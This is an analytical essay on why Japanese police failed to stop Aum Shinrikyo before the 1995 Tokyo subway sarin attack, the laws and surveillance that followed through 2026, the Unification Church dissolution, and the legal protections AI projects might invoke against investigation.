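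The Yomiuri's article deprived the police of much of their evidence, but it may also have saved lives. It prompted Aum to destroy about 20 litres of a solution that was roughly 70 per cent sarin. In March Aum had to make a new batch in a hurry, and produced 5 to 6 litres containing about 30 per cent. The destroyed stock therefore held roughly eight times as much sarin as members took to Tokyo. The MPD equipment officer believes that purer sarin would have killed many more people on the subway.

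Asahara believed that the earthquake had made the police call off their search. When the Kariya abduction brought them close again, he concluded that another disaster could have the same effect. On 15 March members left an attaché case at Kasumigaseki station to spray what they hoped was botulinum toxin. The Independent reported that vapour had come from cases at several Tokyo stations that week, and that fumes had made ten passengers ill on a train in Yokohama earlier in the month. So by the meeting of 17 March, police knew that someone was leaving strange devices in the subway under their headquarters.

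Early on 18 March, Asahara was riding back to Kamikuishiki in his limousine after a dinner in Tokyo. He asked the five followers with him how to deal with the coming search. Murai recalled what Asahara had said about the earthquake and suggested releasing sarin on the subway. According to the court, Asahara agreed because he thought a disaster on that scale would stop the search. He also ordered fake attacks on Aum's own Tokyo headquarters and on the home of a sympathetic scholar, to make the group look like a victim.

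Later that morning Murai told the attackers that their targets were the security police, prosecutors and court staff who got off at Kasumigaseki. They chose carriages that would stop near the exit for police headquarters. Until then Aum had mostly used nerve agents against its personal opponents or, in Matsumoto, against judges and their neighbours, but this attack was aimed at the officials investigating it and everyone on the train with them.

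The approaching search mainly determined when and where Aum attacked, rather than causing the attack. In February 1994, before Matsumoto and long before the soil test, Asahara had already talked of spreading 70 tonnes of sarin over Tokyo. If the police had left Aum alone, it would probably have finished the plant and might have attacked later with far more poison. When Aum faced the same threat in January, it hid its weapons, apparently because it still hoped to survive a search. After the kidnapping, the police had witnesses, a van and fingerprints, and hiding the weapons no longer looked sufficient.

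### Whether someone in the police warned Aum

Someone who knew about the soil result must have told the Yomiuri Shimbun. It is much less certain that anyone in the police warned Aum directly. One of the six MPD officers who were Aum followers could have, and the reviewer of Kakimi's book thinks that a tip-off "cannot be discounted". When the reviewer was reporting on the case in 1995, a police officer told him that Aum had attacked because it learned of the planned raid.

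The timing looks suspicious. The NPA and MPD effectively chose 22 March for the search at a meeting on 17 March, and just after midnight that night Asahara was talking about an imminent search. The issue of *Shukan Shincho* that went on sale on 16 March, which Schreiber summarises, quoted a security official who expected a raid after the coming elections, probably by early May, so a reader relying on the magazine would have thought there were several weeks left.

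But Aum had reason to expect a search even without an informer. Its lawyer, Yoshinobu Aoyama, had told Asahara that reporters were behaving as they had before the 1990 searches over the land at Namino. The news about the van had appeared two days earlier, and the Osaki police had telephoned. The Public Security Intelligence Agency attributes the leaders' alarm to press reports, and the court mentions no source inside the police. When Murai gave the attackers their orders, he said only that a search was coming soon.

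The choice of Monday 20 March does not help to settle whether Aum knew the date of the search. Because 21 March was a public holiday, 20 March was the last working day before the search on 22 March, so it would have suited someone who knew. But 18 March was a Saturday, so anyone who wanted the next weekday rush hour would have chosen the same Monday.

Aum also left much for the police to find, including almost 600 drums of raw materials for sarin and six people in confinement. A group that knew the exact day of the search might have tried to move them, although Aum may not have tried if it expected the attack to stop the search. A leak from one of the six officers is possible, but the press, the abduction and Aum's experience of 1990 are enough to explain what Aum did.

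The risk of a leak was a reason to act sooner with fewer people, whether or not a leak occurred. In November a small group of officials knew about the plan, but by March thousands of officers had to prepare for the search. The army instructors at Asaka guessed within half a day that police were about to search for sarin.

### What an early search might have found and provoked

The best opportunity was in the 37 days between the basic plan and the Yomiuri report, when Aum had no particular reason to expect the police. Police who searched Satyan 7 in December would have found a large, almost complete chemical plant. Japan's Ministry of Justice says members had put raw materials into the plant and operated it to produce sarin. Asahara's lawyers argued that four of its five stages worked badly and the last could not run at all. Even if they were right, a chemist would have recognised what the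 plant was for.

Police might also have found the 20 litres of sarin, some VX, illegal drugs and the 23 machine tools Aum had acquired to make parts for copies of a Soviet military rifle. The machine tools could have been especially useful to prosecutors, since making guns was already a crime in Japan and they would not have had to prove that anyone meant to use the guns.

A search might well have failed. A warrant about the nurse would have covered the places where Aum might have held her and any records about her, but probably not a chemical plant. Officers would have needed someone with them who could recognise the equipment, and a prosecutor ready to ask a judge for another warrant the same day. If they had searched the wrong building and left, they would have given Aum the same warning as the Yomiuri did, and they would have faced a lawsuit.

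Members might also have resisted, which is the more frightening possibility. They believed the state was already attacking them with gas, and some had trained with rifles in Russia. The journalist Andrew Marshall compared their siege mentality to that of the Branch Davidians, an American sect. A raid on its compound near Waco, Texas, in February 1993 led to a long siege and more than 80 deaths. Japanese officials would have remembered Waco. A similar fight at Kamikuishiki could have released nerve agent among officers, members and children, and over neighbouring farms.

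Members outside the compound could have struck elsewhere, as they did after the searches of 22 March. Fujita records that followers tried to release cyanide gas at Shinjuku station in early May, and that a parcel bomb sent to Tokyo's city hall badly injured a man on the day police arrested Asahara. Aum had also taken the 1990 searches as persecution and carried on. But both attacks after the March searches were much smaller than the one on 20 March, which suggests that losing its laboratories and chemists weakened the group faster than the searches angered it.

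### Four options in November

The NPA could have searched at once on a lesser charge, waited for a fuller case, watched Aum closely or warned the public. An immediate search would have surprised Aum and come before it destroyed anything. But police would have faced the full danger of a fight, with only a few days to borrow equipment. A search two or three weeks later, in the first half of December, would have kept most of the surprise and allowed time to train a team.

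Waiting made sense if the police could expect much better evidence and Aum was unlikely to do anything terrible in the meantime. Neither condition held very well. Most of the useful evidence was inside the compound, and the case that finally satisfied everybody came from a new crime in which Aum hurt someone else.

Close surveillance might have protected the people Aum was most likely to attack. In October 1994 Asahara sent members to put VX on the car of a lawyer who helped followers leave, but they found police officers near his home and gave up. The men who attacked Mizuno spent parts of several days near his house, using an empty building opposite as a lookout. Officers following them or guarding him would have had a reasonable chance of noticing this. But the police would have had to watch many members and many possible victims, and keep the operation secret from Aum's followers in the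 MPD. They would also have needed grounds to stop a car. On the night before the subway attack, the attackers drove from Tokyo to Kamikuishiki and back to collect the sarin, but an observer would have seen only about ten people in ordinary cars.

A public warning that named Aum would have led the group to hide everything, as the newspaper report did. But officials could have told hospitals and subway staff how to recognise nerve-agent poisoning, and that the Matsumoto culprits were still free, without mentioning Aum. This would have cost very little. On 20 March the MPD's laboratory identified sarin at 9.34, but the police did not announce it until about eleven. Staff at St Luke's Hospital, which received more than 600 patients, had heard that the poison was a solvent called acetonitrile and could not understand why people were dying of it. The Cabinet Office study reproduces the recollections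 of an army doctor who arrived shortly before ten, recognised the symptoms and recommended the right drugs. If the hospital's doctors had been warned in December, they might not have needed his help.

The most sensible course was probably to search Kamikuishiki in December with borrowed army equipment, quietly warn hospitals, and give Aum's known opponents some protection. Kakimi now accepts part of this. He told The Asahi Shimbun that police could have searched before completing their investigations, because they suspected that Aum had sarin. He was speaking with hindsight, but the suspicion was already in his files that November.

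### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple sum shows where officials could reasonably have disagreed. An early search is better when:

(chance of an attack if police wait − chance of an attack if they search) × harm of an attack > cost of a premature search

The harm from a premature search includes a failed prosecution, lost evidence and damage to innocent believers. The second probability covers the risk that the search provokes an attack, so this harm excludes it. All the numbers below are invented, and all harms are in the same arbitrary units.

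| | Search calms or disarms the group | Search is more provocative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if police wait | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of attack if they search | 4% | 8% |
| Harm of an attack | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm avoided by searching | 6 | 2 |
| Cost of a premature search | 3 | 3 |
| Better choice | Search | Wait |

With these figures, the two choices are equal when a search carries a 7 per cent chance of an attack. Two officials who agreed on everything else could therefore reach opposite decisions if one put the risk at 4 per cent and the other at 8.

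The size of the possible harm matters too. If an attack would be ten times as bad, the expected harm avoided in the right-hand column rises from 2 to 20, and searching becomes much better than waiting. But if searching makes an attack more likely than waiting does, greater harm strengthens the case for waiting. An official who feared a second Waco therefore needed to ask how police could search less provocatively, for example by surprise or with a trained team, before deciding against a search.

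The probabilities also change with time. The Yomiuri report gave Aum a reason to expect the police, so any estimate from 15 December was out of date on 1 January. The Kariya abduction changed the estimate again, because the leaders now had a recent crime to answer for and thought the police were close. The NPA needed to make a new decision within days of each event. It took eight weeks to make one after the Yomiuri report, and it had not quite finished making one after the abduction when the subway attack happened.

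The police seem to have underestimated the chance of an attack. "We were completely behind," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025), explaining that they had not expected one. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent if police wait, and at zero if they search, expects a search to avoid only 1 unit of harm while causing 3, and so will wait. The arithmetic would be correct, but the 1 per cent estimate would be very hard to defend, because seven people had already died in Matsumoto from the poison whose traces the police had found beside Aum's compound, and nobody had yet arrested the people who released it.

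## Controlling Aum after the attack

Police entered Kamikuishiki on 22 March 1995, and within six months they had arrested most of Aum's leaders. They first used laws that had been in force for years. Parliament then passed new ones, some of which Japan still uses against Aum's successors.

### The searches and arrests of 1995

About 3,000 police searched 25 sites on the first day. Between 23 March and 4 September, they carried out more than 500 raids on about 300 places and seized 66,000 items, according to the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They arrested 398 followers in 240 cases, on charges ranging from murder and kidnapping to petty traffic and licensing offences. Tokyo deployed more than 20,000 extra officers on 15 April, when a rumour spread that Asahara had predicted a disaster for that day.

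In a news agency interview quoted by Fujita, Kamigaki, then a deputy head of department at the Tokyo prosecutors' office, said prosecutors hurried because they feared another attack during the public holidays in late April and early May. They wanted to catch all the leaders before then. Japan had no general law against organised crime, so prosecutors used whatever offences they could prove, following the prosecutor-general's order to apply every available law. In April, for example, police arrested the doctor Ikuo Hayashi over a stolen bicycle, and within a month he had confessed to releasing sarin on the subway.

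An arrest for a minor offence is doubtful when the police would normally let the person go with a fine and are using the detention to ask about something else. Kamigaki admitted that the methods were close to illegal and compared them to a wartime footing, in which the police caught people first and left the courts to judge. But a follower who had no part in the attacks might spend weeks in a cell before a court could judge the case.

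All these offences were already crimes before the attack, and parliament passed no new law between 20 and 22 March, so police could have used the same powers in 1994. If they had arrested hundreds of people for minor offences that December, judges might well have objected, and Aum's complaints of persecution would have had some merit. But police did not need mass arrests, because confining the innkeeper and the nurse was a serious crime that gave them a genuine reason to search for evidence.

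At first, few of the arrested followers confessed. They believed they would go to hell if they talked, and some prosecutors fell ill from the strain. Tatsuo Kainaka, the deputy chief of the Tokyo prosecutors, said the breakthrough came when prosecutors happened to see one of Asahara's sermons on television. They then studied his recordings and textbooks, much of which police could have studied years earlier. Followers slowly began to talk to interrogators who understood the doctrine of *poa*.

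### The law against sarin

Parliament passed a law against sarin in April 1995, within five weeks of the attack. Anyone who makes, imports, possesses or transfers sarin without authorisation can go to prison for up to seven years, or ten if they mean to release it. Anyone who releases it and endangers the public can face life imprisonment. The law also covers other substances that the cabinet lists as comparably poisonous, and it exempts authorised research.

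This law closed the gap that had worried detectives in 1994, because prosecutors no longer had to prove an intent to kill. They could not use it against those who had built Satyan 7, since the constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them. The law also does not help police find sarin, because they still need grounds to enter a building. Another law from the same spring, which carried out Japan's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, brought the main ingredients of sarin under government control. That law might have been more useful against Aum, which had bought its chemicals openly through a front company.

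### The dissolution of the religious corporation

Dissolving Aum required no new law, since the grounds for the order had been in the Religious Corporations Law since 1951. In practice, the order mainly affected Aum's property. Kisala notes that a liquidator took over Aum's assets to pay its victims and other creditors, and that the court blocked Aum's attempts to move property to affiliated companies.

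Aum's lawyers argued that losing its buildings would destroy the basis of its followers' religious life. In January 1996 the Supreme Court of Japan partly accepted this. It acknowledged that selling places of worship could disrupt worship, and said that courts must therefore examine carefully whether the constitution allows such an order. It then gave four reasons for upholding this one:

- The law on dissolution had a secular purpose and did not concern belief.
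- Asahara and other leaders had used the corporation's members, buildings and money to make sarin for mass murder, so removing its legal personality was a necessary and appropriate response.
- Any disruption to worship was an indirect effect of the order.
- A court had issued the order after its own scrutiny, which made the procedure fair.

The third reason is the easiest to dispute, because a believer who loses a temple may not care whether the law was meant to cause that loss. But the order left followers free to meet and find new buildings, and many did.

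### Closer supervision of religious corporations

In December 1995 parliament amended the Religious Corporations Law, which had given supervisors almost no way to get information. Religious corporations now had to send their supervisor a list of officers and certain financial records every year. Members and others with a legitimate interest could ask to see the accounts. Corporations active in more than one prefecture came under the Ministry of Education, so a governor in Tokyo would no longer be responsible for a compound in Yamanashi.

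The amendment also let supervisors demand reports and question officers if they suspected misuse of business profits, a wrongly granted certificate or grounds for dissolution. Supervisors had to consult the Religious Juridical Persons Council first, could enter premises only with consent and could not use the power for criminal investigation. Okuya, a legal scholar, explains in *公法判例研究* ("Public Law Case Studies", 2026) that parliament wanted supervisors to have objective material before they asked a court for dissolution.

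Religious groups disagreed about the changes. The association of Shinto shrines welcomed them as a partial improvement. In an article that Kisala reprinted in English, the Catholic writer Shinji Sakai argued that they would do far more to control ordinary religious bodies than groups like Aum. He and other critics suspected that the ruling parties' real target was Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement whose members had helped the opposition make big gains in the July 1995 election. The timing supports their suspicion. According to Sakai, in April, a month after the attack, the government's advisory committee had no plan to revise the law, and it changed its position only from July.

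Sakai was probably also right about Aum. Supervisors first used the new power to question a corporation in November 2022, almost 27 years later. When the Unification Church then withheld some of its answers, the Tokyo District Court fined its head 100,000 yen. A fine of that size is unlikely to have made Aum reveal its sarin plant.

### The change to the Police Law

In 1996 parliament changed the Police Law to deal with organised crimes that threaten public safety over a wide area. In such cases a prefectural force can work outside its own territory even if no crime has occurred within it, and the head of the NPA can tell forces how to divide the work. The change centralises the police only to a limited extent, because the NPA still cannot run an investigation itself and remains under a civilian commission.

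Under these rules, the NPA could have assigned Tokyo detectives to the Aum case in August 1994 instead of waiting for the Kariya abduction, and Kazuo Kaneko of the MPD would have had less reason to work in secret. But the rules would have made no difference on 15 December 1994, when the NPA's own leaders decided that a search was premature.

### The failed attempt to ban Aum

While Aum was appealing against its dissolution, the government also moved to ban it under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act. Parliament had passed this law in 1952, during the Korean War, as a measure against communists. No government had tried to use it against an organisation before. The Socialist Party had strongly opposed the law because it resembled prewar laws, but a Socialist prime minister, Tomiichi Murayama, agreed to its use against Aum.

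A ban would have gone much further than dissolution. Kisala writes that it would have barred former members from meeting or from selling the group's books and videos, and that even publicly opposing the ban could have counted as supporting a subversive group.

The law set strict conditions for a ban. The Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) had to show that Aum had committed violence with a political aim and was likely to do so again. It held hearings at which the group could respond, and then had to persuade the independent Public Security Examination Commission to order the ban. Asahara, by then under arrest, appeared at one hearing and argued that Aum was no longer dangerous. Kisala, writing before the decision, thought this rambling speech might have ensured a ban.

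In January 1997, however, the commission rejected the request. It accepted that Aum had committed political violence, but found too little reason to think the group would do so again soon. This was largely because the police had arrested the leaders and seized the laboratories, while the dissolution had taken away the group's money. The law could have justified a ban when Aum was most dangerous, but officials asked for one only after ordinary criminal investigation had removed much of the danger.

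### The surveillance law of 1999

Aum began to recover in the late 1990s. It recruited, sold computers and moved into new buildings, often against fierce opposition from neighbours. In December 1999 parliament passed a law that allows the state to monitor a group without banning it if the group has committed indiscriminate mass murder.

The trigger is a past mass murder that members carried out as part of the group's activities, together with at least one sign of continuing danger. One such sign is that the person behind the murders still influences the group. Others are that people who took part are still members, that officers from that time still hold office, or that the group keeps a doctrine recommending murder. The Public Security Examination Commission must also find that the authorities need to keep following what the group is doing. An article in a Japanese news outlet, 日本時事新聞's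 *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026), describes the procedure:

1. The head of the PSIA consults the head of the NPA and sends a request to the commission.
2. The commission examines the evidence and the group's reply, and can place the group under surveillance for up to three years.
3. The group reports its members, officers and property within 30 days, and then every three months.
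4. PSIA officers can inspect its premises, and anyone who refuses them or obstructs them commits an offence.
5. The commission can renew the surveillance if the conditions still apply.

If the group seems likely to kill again, or if its conduct makes the danger hard to assess, the commission can also bar it from using buildings or accepting gifts for up to six months at a time. The government must report to parliament every year on its use of the law, as it did for 2025.

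This law closed the gap between a criminal investigation, which needs a suspected offence, and a ban, which needed proof of probable future violence. Inspectors can now visit a successor of Aum just to see what it is doing. But the law would have been little help in 1994, because officials would first have had to show that Aum had carried out the Matsumoto attack. If they could have shown that, they could have arrested the attackers.

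### Aleph and the other successors in 2026

Aum renamed itself Aleph in 2000. The commission placed it under surveillance that January and has renewed the order eight times. The order now covers three main groups: Aleph, a smaller group that split from it, and Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), led by Asahara's former spokesman Fumihiro Joyu. The first two openly revere Asahara. The PSIA believes that Hikari no Wa also reveres him but hides it to escape surveillance.

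On 2 November 2026 the agency asked for a ninth renewal, because the current term ends on 31 January 2027. It also wants the groups to report how they collect money and other gifts. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agency carried out 106 inspections at a total of 129 places in 15 prefectures between the renewal of January 2024 and the end of October 2026. On 27 October nine officers spent just over seven hours in an Aleph building in Yokohama, the 27th inspection there, and found many photographs of Asahara and recordings of his sermons.

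Inspectors often learn less than you would expect from these numbers. In its annual review published in December 2025, the Public Security Intelligence Agency complained that members ignore questions or reply that they have no duty to answer. Aleph is slow to open its doors and films the officers. The agency has a reason to stress this because it is asking for more powers, but the 1999 law does let people remain silent in practice.

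In September 2026 the Public Security Examination Commission barred Aleph for six months from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting gifts. It was the eighth such order. The commission found that in two reports that year Aleph had left out:

- Asahara's second son and his widow, whom the commission considers officers and members;
- all its lay members and all its members under 20;
- three sites;
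- eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts.

The summary of the order mentions no weapons or attack plans. The commission argued that so much information was missing that the danger was hard to judge. Aleph could therefore probably avoid these restrictions by reporting fully, and in 2021 the PSIA withdrew its first request after the group submitted a report. Aleph did not attend the 2026 hearing.

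The government calls Asahara's second son Aleph's de facto ruler. He denies ever having belonged to the group and is suing the state for 3 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). In March 2025, PSIA officers tried to inspect the flat in Saitama Prefecture where he lived with his mother, and she reportedly refused. Police searched it 19 days later on suspicion that the refusal was a crime, and found tens of millions of yen in cash, photographs of Asahara and books of his teaching. The cash and books might equally have belonged to the mother, who has reportedly received 400,000 yen a month from Aleph since about 2002 for the use of paintings.

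The Saitama search also shows how the 1999 law works with ordinary police powers. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but refusing them entry is a specific offence that police can cite in a warrant. When Aum turned officers away from the gate at Kamikuishiki in July 1994, the refusal alone gave police no such offence to cite.

### The Unification Church case

In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving the Unification Church, a very different group from Aum. The South Korean-based church came under scrutiny after the man accused of fatally shooting former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022 blamed it for his family's financial troubles. ABC News' *A Japanese court orders the dissolution of the Unification Church, report says* notes that this was the first such order based on civil law, and that the two earlier cases, including Aum's, had involved crimes.

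The table compares the grounds in the Supreme Court's 1996 decision on Aum and its decision of 22 June 2026.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Unification Church |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making sarin for mass murder | Wrongful pressure on people to donate, from 1973 to 2022 |
| Law broken | Criminal law | Civil Code, Article 709, on compensation for wrongful harm |
| Link to the corporation | Leaders used its members, buildings and money | It set fundraising targets that members could not meet by acceptable means |
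| Why the court thought dissolution necessary | The gravity of the acts | The church had taken no effective preventive measures, would probably continue, and no other remedy would work |
| Time from application to final ruling | Seven months | Two years and eight months |

The main legal dispute was over the words "violated laws" in Article 81. In Aum's case, the Tokyo High Court had taken them to mean breaking a prohibition or command in the Penal Code or another statute. The church's lawyers used this definition to argue that Article 709 forbids nothing and only determines who must pay for harm.

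The Supreme Court settled the question in March 2025, when it ruled on the fine for withholding answers. The judges agreed that Article 709 is not itself a prohibition. But they reasoned that someone who commits a civil wrong still acts unlawfully, and that a corporation involved in many such wrongs could be just as unfit to keep its legal personality. They did not think this reading was too loose, because Article 81 also requires clear and serious harm to public welfare. They also rejected the argument that only acts by a corporation's leaders could count.

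Okuya finds the first step a little forced, because the court denied that Article 709 prohibits anything and then treated a breach of it as a violation of law. The argument from the purpose of Article 81 is more convincing. By the time the ministry began asking questions in 2022, courts had found the church's followers liable in 22 civil cases involving more than 100 victims and over 1.5 billion yen in damages.

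This broader reading might have helped in 1989, when the parents of Aum's renunciants were complaining about donations. But the parents had few court judgments to cite, and building a record like the one against the church would have taken years of lawsuits. In July 2026 the Agency for Cultural Affairs sent the ruling to every prefecture and asked officials to work with consumer advice centres and gather information about religious corporations. Tokyo's officials had no such instruction when they received the complaints about Aum.

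### Civil liberties objections and the replies

Local officials committed some of the worst excesses. After the attack, many municipalities refused to register Aum members as residents, which made it hard for them to vote or get health insurance. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that officials could not refuse to register someone who had actually moved to their area, even out of fear for public safety.

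The film-maker Tatsuya Mori, who spent months with Aum's remaining followers, recorded a questionable arrest for his documentary *A*. An officer and a follower fell to the ground during a street check, and police arrested the follower for hurting the officer. They released him after the defence obtained Mori's footage. Police had good reason to watch Aum closely, but this arrest did nothing to prevent an attack.

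Mori also argues more broadly, in *Poison Gas, Terror, and the Historical Imagination* (Mori, 2005), that fear of Aum let parliament pass restrictive laws that would previously have caused an outcry. He lists the 1999 surveillance law, a wiretapping law, a law on the national flag and anthem, and laws connected with new defence guidelines agreed with the United States. The first two fit his argument well. The others had different causes, and he offers little evidence that the attack decided the votes.

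The objection to the surveillance law itself is that it may never end. Asahara can no longer withdraw his teaching, since Japan executed him in 2018, but the PSIA still cites his influence as a ground for renewal. The government answers that the commission must look at fresh evidence every three years. In its statement on the 2024 renewal, the commission cited continuing devotion to Asahara, a doctrine that implicitly recommended murder, and neighbours' fear. Fear is a weak reason for restricting a group, because neighbours may fear a harmless one. The doctrine is a much better reason, since Aum's members had acted on it.

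Courts have ruled both for and against these decisions. In 2017 the Tokyo District Court cancelled the surveillance of Hikari no Wa, but the Tokyo High Court restored it in 2019. In December 2024 a court rejected a claim for damages over restrictions on Aleph. In a separate case in February 2026, the Tokyo High Court ordered the state to give Asahara's remains to his daughter, according to Jiji Press' *High Court Orders Ex-Aum Leader's Remains Handed Over to 2nd Daughter* (2026). The state had wanted to keep the remains because followers might misuse them.

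Aleph won damages over a police statement blaming Aum for the shooting of the NPA's chief, Takaji Kunimatsu. Police arrested several people connected with Aum during the inquiry, but prosecutors never charged anyone with the shooting. When the time limit for charges ran out in March 2010, the MPD announced that Aum members had carried out the attack as an organised act, and published a summary of its findings on its website. Aleph sued for defamation, and the courts ordered the Tokyo government to pay it one million yen. The Supreme Court let that decision stand in 2014. The police argued that the public had an interest in the results of a 15-year inquiry. But they could have described the evidence without declaring guilt, and the people they accused would never have a trial in which to respond.

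Introvigne (2026), in *Japan’s Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, criticizes the decision as rapid and thinly reasoned, and worries about the state's neutrality. Introvigne edits a magazine that campaigns for religious minorities. The decision does run to only four pages, and it came about three months after the High Court's. However, the case had already gone through two courts, and the Supreme Court considered milder measures, including a recent law against improper requests for donations, and concluded that none would be enough.

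### The missing inquiry and the lost records

Japan has punished Aum's members and changed its laws. Parliamentary committees questioned officials and the trials examined the crimes, but no parliamentary or independent inquiry has examined why the authorities failed to stop the group. According to Fujita, no academic institution carried out a comprehensive study either. Kainaka replied to complaints about unanswered questions by saying that the investigations and trials had largely established Aum's chain of command, motives and methods. This reasonably answers questions about Aum, but it does not explain why the police failed to stop the group.

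Jiji Press' *オウム解散命令の記録廃棄 「永久保存」対象外、06年に* (2022) reports that on 8 March 2006 the Tokyo District Court threw away its file on Aum's dissolution. Under the Supreme Court's internal rules, courts were supposed to keep the records of cases that had attracted wide public attention, but nobody had marked this one for preservation. The district court discovered the loss during a review that began after other missing files came to light in 2019, and admitted that it had not followed the purpose of the rules. The published rulings survive, but historians and lawyers can no longer consult the court's file of evidence and arguments from the first such case.

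In 2020 the court began keeping the files of all cases printed in the Supreme Court's official reports. The Aum decision had appeared there in 1996, so this practice would have saved its file. The authorities have decided to keep the criminal trial records permanently. Fujita wants researchers to collect the police and prosecutors' papers as well, and to interview the surviving prisoners and former members.

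## Legal protections that AI projects can invoke

Aum's status as a religious corporation kept its supervising agency from seeing its accounts, but it did not stop the police from seeking a search warrant. Similarly, some American and European legal protections would stop officials from examining an artificial intelligence project in 2026, while others only appear to.

### Projects protected by belief or by law

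Some AI projects are protected by belief, meaning that they have religious or ideological aims and anyone who investigates them has to respect the members' freedom of belief. A project is protected by law if a rule limits what the authorities may demand of it or do to it. A church that trained its own model could claim both protections, while a company that sells a chatbot would normally have only the legal one.

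The best-known AI church is Way of the Future, which the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in California in 2015. It was a tax-exempt religious corporation whose stated purpose was to develop and promote a godhead based on AI. According to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), official records show that it dissolved at the end of 2020. It gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil rights fund. That sum had not changed since 2017, so the church can hardly have been training large models. Levandowski later revived it, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) cites a report of a "couple thousand" followers, a figure that comes from Levandowski himself. Prosecutors had charged him with stealing trade secrets, and President Trump pardoned him, but that case concerned self-driving cars, not the church.

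Ideological projects are more common. EleutherAI, for example, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who thought research on large language models should be open to everyone, and it has published its models for anyone to use.

Nobody should treat such beliefs as evidence of a crime. The police had reason to suspect Aum because its members had abducted people and bought the ingredients for sarin, which would have been grounds to suspect any group, whatever it believed.

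### Freedom of religion

American law gives religious conduct limited protection. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against two men who were fired and then denied unemployment benefits for taking the drug peyote in a Native American church. It held that believers must obey a neutral law that applies to everyone. Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, under which the federal government may seriously burden a religious practice only if it has a compelling reason and no milder means would work. In 2006 the Court applied the act to protect a church whose members, about 130 of them in the United States, drank a hallucinogenic tea. A sincere AI church could try the same argument against a federal rule that required a licence to train large models. The act does not bind the states, though many have similar laws.

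In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the US Supreme Court decided that judges may ask whether people sincerely hold a belief, but not whether it is true. A company that called itself a church to escape regulation could therefore lose in court, but judges could not rule against a genuine church on the grounds that its doctrine sounded absurd.

Police can search a church on the same grounds as any other building. They need a judge's approval and probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime.

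American churches have much more protection from routine supervision. They do not have to file the annual financial return that most charities file. The tax office may open an inquiry into a church's taxes only if a senior Treasury official reasonably believes, on facts recorded in writing, that the church may owe tax or may not qualify for exemption. Aum's supervisor was in a similar position. But the American restriction does not apply to criminal investigations.

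In April 2026 the US Supreme Court made it easier for such groups to contest a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donors' names from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based anti-abortion group that runs pregnancy centres. The justices agreed unanimously that the group could challenge the demand in federal court, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the group could do so even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The ruling lets the group continue its lawsuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court hands crisis pregnancy center win* (2026), but it concerned only the right to bring the case, so New Jersey may still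 get the names.

Under Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may never restrict what people believe, but it may limit religious practice by law where necessary for reasons such as public safety. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Jehovah's Witnesses who kept notes on the people they visited had to follow data protection law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no exemption for religious developers either.

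No court seems to have decided whether training a model can be a religious act. The answer might matter for a licensing rule, but it would make little difference to a criminal investigation. If detectives had evidence of a serious crime but held off on seeking a warrant because the suspects were religious, they would be showing the same self-restraint as the Japanese police.

### Free speech for code, weights and outputs

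Developers can also argue that AI is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects along with religion. The argument differs for human-written source code, a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds) and the model's outputs.

Around 2000, federal appeals courts accepted that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing plastic pistols without serial numbers, has since tested how far this protection goes. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who were not registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026), writing for the appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the First Amendment does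 not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had described its files too vaguely for the judges to tell whether they were expressive, and it had turned down a chance to add detail.

Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision, Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier*, by lawyers who campaign for gun control, stresses that anyone seeking speech protection for code must now show that its use is expressive. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) sees some benefit for technology companies too, because the judges confirmed that some code is protected speech. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expression to be protected, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. *SCOTUS Directs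 New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that the justices had told New Jersey to respond.

Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. A Lawfare article argues that weights only instruct a machine, while people also use source code to express ideas to each other. This seems right under Krause's test, since people don't read a file of billions of numbers for the ideas in it. But researchers do study weights, and a developer could argue that the choices made in training are a form of editing. Trevino and Nikolich were still examining the question in *Securing the Weights* in April 2026.

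The First Amendment claim is strongest for AI outputs. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that they are protected because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI firms make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies arrange posts. However, Justice Barrett wondered in that case whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves such decisions to an AI. The first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to call it that, and the case then settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

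These disputes matter a great deal for laws that would ban publishing a model or restrict what a chatbot can tell people, but much less for a criminal investigation. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration, though it told judges to be especially exact about what a warrant for such a search covers.

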